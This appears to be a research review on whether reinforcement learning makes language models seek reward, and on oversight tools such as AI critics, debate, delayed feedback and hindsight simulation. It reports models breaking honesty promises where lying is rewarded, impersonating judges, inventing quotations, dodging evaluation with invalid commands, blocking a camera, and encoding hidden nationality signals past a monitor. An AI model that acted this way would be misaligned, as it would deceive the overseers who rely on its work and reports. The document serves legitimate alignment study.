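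They needed the conflict because an earlier method, which described one authority at a time, had failed. Models drew inferences about the authorities it left out. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style and inferred that the leadership did too. With two authorities in conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had been trained to please.

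Højmark and colleagues examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the evaluator, but their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

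| Version of o3 | Evaluator rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Evaluator rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often with the first set of documents as with no documents. Its honesty with the second set depended on the belief that honesty would earn reward. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to be rewarded there, and still lie where it expects lying to be rewarded.

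Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Its average shift toward the evaluator's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can favor something like an evaluation simulator. But they come from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, in coding tasks where strong training makes attention to the evaluator most likely. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't control for. The method does avoid the common problem that a model may recognize an ordinary test. When asked outright to choose between an evaluator and users, one model chose the users because evaluators would reward that choice.

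The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model whose versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks are published. The training did not make Olmo more inclined to side with the evaluator. Olmo differs from the original model in too many ways to tell why the results differ, but the finding suggests that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking.

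### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks. If the coins had been in different places, the game-playing agent could not have relied on running to the right. But reward-seeking works in every training environment, so more variety may reinforce it.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during training, so that researchers can test such arguments. *Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model to explore when training selects for reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

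An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, divided equally among its training environments. In each environment, some local habit earns the reward, and the model tries it once in 100 attempts. Reward-seeking works in every environment, but the model tries it only once in 10,000 attempts.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Times training rewards each local habit | Times training rewards reward-seeking |
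|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

With one environment, the local habit gets a hundred times as much reinforcement as reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments, reward-seeking gets ten times as much as any single habit. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would need ten times as many environments to get the same reinforcement as a local habit. The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar relation, in which greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

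Reward-seeking works in almost every environment, but honestly trying to do what users want also works in most of them. After learning from human examples, a model may be far more likely to try that than to reason about its evaluator. Training in varied environments would weaken habits that work only in some of them, but it wouldn't favor reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the evaluator rejects honest work and rewards something else.

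Suppose honest work is 5,000 times as common as reward-seeking when training begins. If evaluators wrongly reject honest work in 1 percent of tasks, and this raises the odds of reward-seeking relative to honest work by 1 percent per round of training, reward-seeking would become as common as honest work after about 860 rounds. If both rates were 0.1 percent, it would take about 8,500 rounds. Without any wrongful rejections, reward-seeking would not become as common as honest work.

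Real training doesn't proceed at such a steady rate, but the example suggests that reducing the evaluators' predictable mistakes would help most. Making those mistakes a tenth as common would delay reward-seeking by more than 7,000 rounds, while making honest work ten times as common at the start would delay it by only about 230.

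## Can AI critics help people catch convincing but flawed work?

A model gains by misleading its evaluators only where they make mistakes it can exploit. Evaluators may make fewer of those mistakes with the help of an AI critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's work and explains them. The critic may not need to be able to do the work itself because, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues wrote in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them."

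In one test task, a model has to choose true or false for each letter in a logical formula so that every clause holds. Finding the right combination may take a long search, but a critic can refute a wrong answer by naming one clause that fails, and a person can check that clause in seconds. If most work is like this, people could supervise AI systems with a critic's help even when they could not check the work alone. As models got better at producing convincing work, they would also get better at criticizing it.

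### How a critic changes the reward

Training with a critic usually goes as follows:

1. A model called the generator produces an output, such as a program.
2. The critic receives the task and the output and writes a critique. For example, it might point out that the program crashes if a file is empty.
3. A person reads both, checks the critic's claims, and approves or rejects the output.
4. The generator earns reward if the person approves. The critic earns reward if the person finds the critique accurate and useful or, in some versions, whenever the person rejects the output.

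Suppose 200 of a generator's 1,000 outputs are flawed. An evaluator working alone catches half of the flawed outputs and rejects 10 percent of the good ones. The evaluator then approves 100 flawed outputs and 720 good ones, so about 12 percent of the approved work is flawed.

Now suppose a critic raises the catch rate to 80 percent, but its mistaken objections raise the share of good outputs rejected to 20 percent. The evaluator approves 40 flawed outputs and 640 good ones, so about 6 percent of the approved work is flawed. The critic has halved that share, but the evaluator rejects 80 more good outputs. The generator also has more incentive to do good work, because a good output is now 60 percentage points more likely to be approved than a flawed one, up from 40.

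### What happens when the generator adapts

The 80 percent catch rate applies to flaws the generator produces before it trains against the critic. Suppose each flaw is either visible, so that evaluators always reject the work, or hidden, so that they treat the work exactly like good work. A hidden flaw might be a bug in code that is too dense to read, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. To match the figures above, about 111 of the 200 flaws must be hidden from an evaluator working alone, and 50 from an evaluator with a critic.

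Visible flaws never earn reward, so training removes them. The generator may learn to repair the work or to disguise the flaws. The table shows how much of the approved work would then be flawed.

| | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Generator repairs all visible flaws | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Generator repairs half and disguises half | 15.6% | 12.5% |
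| Generator disguises all visible flaws | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Before training, the critic halves the share of flawed work, but it reduces that share by only a fifth if the generator disguises half of its visible flaws. If the generator disguises all of them, the critic makes no difference. How much a critic helps depends on whether it makes disguising a flaw harder than repairing it. The filter that Williams and colleagues used in their booking experiment did not do this. The model stopped inventing bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

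The critic in the example never changes. But developers can also train it on the generator's new flaws, and then the result depends on which of the two learns faster.

### The first AI critics

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. To test whether the critiques helped people notice real flaws, they asked some participants to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other participants then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight critiques from the model.

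Participants found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws. The critiques didn't seem to make people object to things that were fine, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the objections valid when participants had critiques and 73 percent when they didn't.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. This supports the hope that AI critics will keep up with the models whose work they check. But the models had learned from human examples, and the researchers did not know whether the trend would hold if reinforcement learning were used to train models to write both the summaries and the critiques. They also found signs that a model could often tell that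 a summary was flawed without explaining the flaw in a critique. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

OpenAI tried critics on real training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with human feedback to find errors in computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors also checked their bugs against an existing critic and tried to choose ones it sometimes missed.

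CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were from the group of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and did not know some of the software libraries involved.

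CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims tended to catch more real bugs and include more invented ones. Critiques that contractors edited were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques contractors wrote alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless." When CriticGPT found a problem, a person reviewed the example alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these reviews, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Still, it shows that critics can find errors that human feedback would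 otherwise have rewarded.

Neither research team trained a new generator on the improved judgments. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal test but found it too expensive. Both teams' results therefore correspond to the first row of the table above, before the generator has adapted to those judgments.

### When help misleads the evaluator

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Several experiments have tested how serious this problem is.

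Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups. They focused on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60 percent of the time.

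Showing people search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone. Showing two opposing analyses, a simple form of debate, made no clear difference either way.

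When the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, who by then had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy. The full output, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A critic that helps inexperienced evaluators may therefore reduce the accuracy of experienced ones.

Jain and colleagues did find a way to combine people and AI that worked well earlier, when the participants were less skilled. They let the assistant decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to groups of people who could see its evidence. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the assistant alone. But a system trained to deceive might make sure the assistant was confident that the system's false claims were true, and then no person would check them.

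*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. The 192 participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and could question the system as much as they liked. The system alone was right on 75 percent of the questions, while people who had talked to it were right on 71 percent, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

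Someone who accepted every answer would also catch none of the system's mistakes, so accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor measure of how well people can detect deception. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the system got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs further testing.

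AI assistance worked better in a study of default judgments, which courts issue when one side of a case never responds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people with an AI assistant found at least as many invalid cases for six of seven legal requirements, and that their objections were at least as accurate for all seven. Participants sometimes trusted the assistant too much but still caught most of its mistakes. The study recommends looking for tasks where people can check an answer faster than they can find one, the same condition that makes the logical formula easy to criticize.

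### Making two models argue

A single critic can mislead an evaluator because nobody challenges its claims. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The winner is rewarded, so each model has a reason to expose the other's false claims. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, the best strategy for both models will be to tell the truth.

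Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges who read a debate answered correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who answered without one. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When they instead heard from a single adviser, which sometimes argued for the wrong answer, greater persuasiveness made them less accurate.

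In that experiment, the judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could quote it. Expert work is harder to evaluate because someone who sees the relevant evidence may still not understand it. Two later studies gave the debaters no story to quote and chose subjects on which people already had beliefs, many of them false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. Both studies also tested a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

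| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgments in both studies, while a single adviser did not. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49.3 percent of people who started with the right answer kept it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. An evaluator who gets help only from the model under evaluation is in much the same position.

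Even with the gains from debate, more than four in ten people chose the false answer. The starting figure was low because Carro and colleagues had deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that decline could be due to chance.

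### Debaters who use tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether persuasive tricks could win debates. They took detective stories with known culprits and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgment, such as using logical fallacies or needless jargon, adding length, or anchoring readers to an interpretation early on. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a bonus for choosing correctly.

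The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random might have had less effect. Only 30 percent of people recognized which side was using a trick, but those who did were less likely to choose that side.

Speaking order had an even larger effect. People identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The two figures average 52 percent, little better than chance.

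This experiment does not show that training with debate would favor lies, because the tricks could help the honest side too. If both debaters learned to use them equally well, much of the effect might cancel out, leaving the judge's verdicts noisier but no more favorable to falsehood. As the theorems about honest reporting showed, random errors slow learning without making dishonesty the better policy. Tricks become dangerous when they help the false side more, perhaps because the honest side already has good evidence and gains less from them. Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use, so they did not test what debaters would learn from training.

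### Arguments that are too long to check

Debate also faces a more basic objection, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a 100-step argument. Every step looks plausible, but at least one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails. If only one step is wrong and the honest debater challenges a step at random, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the error.

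The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long, complicated argument, because many true conclusions also need long arguments. Using AI critics assumes that flaws are easier to find than to hide. Finding a flaw in the logical formula is easy because every clause is short and the critic can test each one. But finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument may take far more work than hiding it did.

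Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. The models break down the disputed claim in the same way, until they reach something a person can judge.

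The estimator can rate the whole argument as doubtful without finding the mistake. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance of being right, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To object, the prover would have to identify which steps deserve a higher estimate, which it can't reliably do if it can't locate the flaw in its own argument.

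Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win in this way with about as much computation as its opponent. But the proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The chain of 100 steps is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the chance that the whole argument is right from 37 to about 90 percent. The method therefore works for true claims that have a stable argument in their favor, and it is unclear how many difficult claims do. It also depends on people judging the smallest claims well, which the detective stories give some reason to doubt.

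### Training the critic and generator together

Most of these experiments tested finished models. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and trained a generator against a critic, as they describe in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model takes the place of the human evaluator.)

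The same model acted as both generator and critic. The generator solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its final answers were right, voting eight times on each solution. If six votes favored the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure what the model had learned.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's own checks became shorter and more superficial.

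With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator did not learn to impersonate it. The generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near the peak as training continued. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't rely on stopping training at the right moment.

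In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. This fits the example of hidden flaws, in which a fixed critic loses its value as the generator adapts.

The critic also learned to mislead the judge. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote much longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge preferred longer arguments. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply made the judge more accurate, though both sides used capital letters and bold text to seem more convincing.

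Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead models to deceive the judge unless developers restrict what the models can do. A word limit is a simple restriction, but it also prevents an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. This means the critic did not always fail because it couldn't recognize a wrong solution. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. A person might be a better judge, but the experiment involved only AI judges and mathematics problems with definite answers.

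### Flaws that the critic and the generator share

A critic helps most when it catches flaws that the evaluator misses. In the first example, an evaluator working alone missed half of the flaws. Suppose the critic alone would miss 40 percent, and the evaluator accepts every valid criticism. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of the flaws, which gives the catch rate of 80 percent. But if the evaluator would also miss every flaw that the critic misses, 40 percent will get through. About 11 percent of the approved work would then be flawed, hardly better than the 12 percent without a critic, and the evaluator would still reject twice as many good outputs.

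Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety measures in general. Ten measures that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same situations, using all ten would be no safer than using one. From a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many current methods share ways of failing.

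Developers often make the critic from the same model as the generator, as Saunders et al. and Kenton et al. did, so the critic has all the generator's knowledge. This is useful against deliberate deception but less useful against honest mistakes. If a model wrongly judges a software library to be secure, a copy of it will probably make the same mistake.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for solving open mathematical problems, in which AI critics helped keep out wrong proofs on almost every problem. On one problem, however, a critic that had seen the earlier attempts accepted seven versions of an incomplete solution, while a critic that had not seen them rejected all seven. Even a copy of the same model may therefore help if it has not seen the reasoning that led to the mistake.

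On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited works did not prove. The researchers then gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified how much was missing only after it was shown a solution written by people. A critic therefore needs to judge how much an unusual step matters as well as notice it.

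*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, answered only 15.7 percent of the benchmark's questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3 percent of its verdicts on critiques. That suggests a weak evaluator can judge criticism of work it could not do. But if nearly all the critiques were valid, a model that accepted every one would score just as well. The stronger model could also have made some of the same mistakes.

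### Critics that always object

A critic rewarded whenever an evaluator rejects something has an incentive to object to everything. Early in training, the critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Christiano's 2021 story ends with people no longer listening to watchdogs of this kind, because the watchdogs can always find something frightening to report.

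Suppose a critic raises an alarm about 95 percent of flawed outputs and 90 percent of good ones. If 20 percent of all outputs are flawed, an alarm raises the probability of a flaw only to about 21 percent. The critic flags almost every flawed output, but an evaluator learns almost nothing from an alarm alone. The evaluator has to judge the content of the objection, which is easy if it is about a line of code that crashes and much harder if it is about the bad effects a plan will have in ten years.

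Critics can also keep objecting to sound work that is hard to judge. On one mathematical problem, the critic in *ProofCouncil* rejected the solution at every stage, even though human referees judged it correct, with only minor revisions needed.

Research on AI safety is often hard to judge too, and developers may increasingly want AI systems to evaluate it. But developers can't assume that a critic that can find bugs will also recognize a bad plan for making AI safe.

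More persuasive models would not necessarily make evaluators more accurate. The skill that helps an honest critic convince an evaluator that a flaw is real could also help the generator explain the flaw away. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters helped judges when both sides had the skill and the judges could see quotations from the story. Nobody knows whether persuasiveness would still help judges if both models were far more persuasive and the judges had no text to check them against.

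## Does the truth come out soon enough to correct the training?

A critic has to find a flaw before the evaluator reaches a verdict, but many flaws come to light afterward, when a program crashes or an investment loses money. Developers could wait for this later evidence of how a result turned out, called delayed ground truth, and then penalize results that had only looked good. People do this successfully for years in Christiano's 2021 story.

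### How many fakes do people have to catch?

Suppose a faked result always earns a reward of R. Honest work earns R with probability p and otherwise nothing, because it sometimes fails. People later discover a fake with probability d and subtract a penalty L. On average, honest work is then worth pR and a fake is worth R − dL, so honesty pays when

dL > (1 − p)R.

If R is 1, p is 0.6 and L is 10, honest work has a higher expected reward than faking once people discover more than 4 percent of fakes. Training can therefore favor honest work even if 19 out of 20 fakes go unnoticed. On a task where honest work never succeeds, people have to discover more than 10 percent of fakes.

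Developers can lower the threshold by raising the penalty. If L is 100, discovering just over 0.4 percent of fakes is enough. But at that rate a policy would produce about 250 fakes, on average, before its first penalty, and training would reinforce faking in the meantime. A larger penalty also makes false accusations more damaging. If people wrongly condemn a share f of honest results, the condition becomes (d − f)L > (1 − p)R, which no penalty can satisfy when people condemn honest work as often as fakes.

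So far every fake has had the same chance of discovery. Suppose instead that some fakes are crude and others careful, with R, p and L as before.

| Approach | Chance of earning the reward | Chance of discovery | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | none | 0.60 |
| Crude fake | 100% | 50% | −4.00 |
| Careful fake | 100% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Careful fake that often fails | 65% | 1% | 0.55 |

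The penalty removes the advantage of crude fakes, but a careful fake that always goes undetected still gets more reward than honest work. In effect, training now rewards results that nobody exposes during the feedback period, rather than results that look good today. If developers collect feedback for one year, a fake that fails after two years gets the same reward as a real success.

Training favors honest work only where a lasting fake is harder to produce than the real thing. With these numbers, that requires careful faking to fail at least 30 percent of the time. This is plausible when people go on to use the result. A badly designed bridge will sag under traffic even if it passed inspection, and a bridge that never sags is more or less a good bridge. Lasting fakes are much easier to produce when people can check only a record, especially one that the AI system keeps.

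### When fixing problems hides them

John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that penalizing visible problems tends to leave hidden ones. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software still fails for customers and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing.

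Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect. It fixes some problems but selects for the ones people systematically overlook, even when the system isn't very capable. He considers RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong, and RLHF makes failures harder to see.

How serious this is depends on where the hidden problems come from. If a program has 80 visible bugs and 20 hidden ones, fixing the visible ones makes the program much better, even though all the remaining bugs are hidden. The executive's scheme did harm because silencing an error was easier than fixing it. A bonus based on contract renewals a year later would have been harder to earn by silencing errors.

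Wentworth also considers the objection that organizations have always given people reasons to hide problems, and humanity has survived. He replies that it was hard to wipe out the human species with only twentieth-century human capabilities. His argument gives a reason to expect hidden problems, but even by his account, whether they lead to catastrophe depends on how much damage a system can do before anyone finds them.

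Cursor has tried to correct its coding model, Composer, quickly, using what happens after the model's work reaches users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the earlier version, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

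Composer also learned to cheat. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both tricks and changed the rewards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users need working code, and that each attempt helps the company find a flaw in the training. Their two cases support this, but in both the model avoided being judged rather than making bad code look good. The company could also report only the tricks it noticed.

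### Outcomes the model cannot influence

A wrong forecast can almost never pass as correct once the outcome is known. However persuasive an election forecast sounds, the result will show whether it was right, and the forecaster usually can't change the result.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events days to weeks ahead. The model received only news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability that the event would happen. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

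This reward favors honest probabilities. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent earns −0.61 on average, while a forecast of 90 percent, perhaps given to sound more confident, earns −0.76.

On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model with seven times as many parameters.

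All the events had already happened, so nobody had to wait for the results. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used the same approach but let the model search for its own evidence. They trained it on about 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

The trained model scored 0.254 on new questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better, but answering 50 percent to everything would have beaten both with 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain. Even so, training did more to correct the model's overconfidence or underconfidence than to help it predict these events.

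Afifi and colleagues also had to prevent two kinds of cheating. They filtered out web pages that could reveal the answer, and they gave refusals to forecast a lower reward than a forecast of 50 percent, so that the model could not avoid being judged as Composer had.

Training on past events works because the forecast doesn't change what happens. Developers can't judge a new factory design or a piece of advice this way, because there is no record of what would have followed. They have to try the plan and wait, or simulate the consequences.

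### Asking people after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice before asking for feedback on it. The chatbot helped customers choose among three products. It could see each product's features, but the customers had to ask about them. Someone who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, might be happy to hear that one had it and be disappointed only after buying it and finding that it didn't.

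The training worked as follows:

1. A language model playing the customer talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy, if anything.
2. Under ordinary feedback, the simulated customer then judged the conversation. Under hindsight feedback, it first learned whether the product met its needs.
3. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train the chatbot toward the preferred conversations.

The customer's true utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the cheapest suitable option scoring highest. In one set of simulations, ordinary feedback produced a chatbot with nearly perfect satisfaction ratings and an average true utility of −0.71. Hindsight feedback reduced the ratings but raised true utility to 0.18.

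The team then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one of them.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so an evaluator who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful one.

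The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a higher reward by creating false hopes. When the researchers used a much smaller model to simulate outcomes, average true utility was still 0.12. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had defined every product's features, and a customer would soon notice if a television lacked one. A simulator would be far less reliable at predicting the effects of a new drug or a change in the law.

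People who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not have been corrected, much like the booking model that learned to discourage travel. The hindsight-trained chatbot's average utility of 0.43 means that at least 43 percent of its users bought something suitable, but some of the others may have missed a good purchase this way.

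Liang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much can go wrong after the feedback period. If N is the number of steps the evaluator sees, later events can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit shrinks because the formula gives less weight to later events and assumes a bound on how bad any one of them can be. A disaster just after the feedback ends could violate both assumptions.

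### A reason to control the later evidence

Rewarding later outcomes gives a system a reason to influence them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this in a simple simulated grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both into the hole and score twice.

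Agents trained to maximize reward over a short horizon pushed in one box, as intended. With a longer horizon, the reward from the second box reinforced the earlier move that blocked the camera, so agents learned to block it.

The researchers found something similar in a language model that reviewed loan applications. The model first wrote a summary, which was not supposed to mention the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When the decision affected the reward for the summary, the model learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than others. It almost never triggered the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality.

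Farquhar and colleagues propose rewarding each step for how useful an overseer expects it to be, ignoring what actually happens next. This prevented the multi-step cheating in their experiments. But the hidden signals returned when they based the reward for a summary on the decision a separate, fixed model then made.

They therefore consider foresight safer than hindsight for future superhuman systems. They accept that foresight may reduce performance, since an overseer would not reward a brilliant plan that looked like a mistake. Foresight also leaves the overseer open to the false promises that hindsight corrected in the shopping experiment. Which method is worse depends on whether the system can more easily mislead people about the future or control what they later observe. A shopping chatbot can do little to hide a television's resolution from the person who bought it, whereas a system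 that runs a company's accounts could perhaps hide a loss for years.

### Taking back executives' pay

Companies have tried a similar penalty on executives. Under a clawback rule, a board can reclaim pay that was based on misstated accounts. Earlier studies found that companies with such rules misstated their accounts less often and that investors trusted their reported earnings more.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, looked at whether executives had simply changed methods. They matched 236 American companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that didn't, using data from 2000 to 2009. They distinguished two ways to raise reported earnings:

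- Managers can adjust accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. Regulators and auditors may object, and a correction can trigger the clawback.
- Managers can cut real spending, such as research or advertising. The accounts remain accurate, so the clawback doesn't apply.

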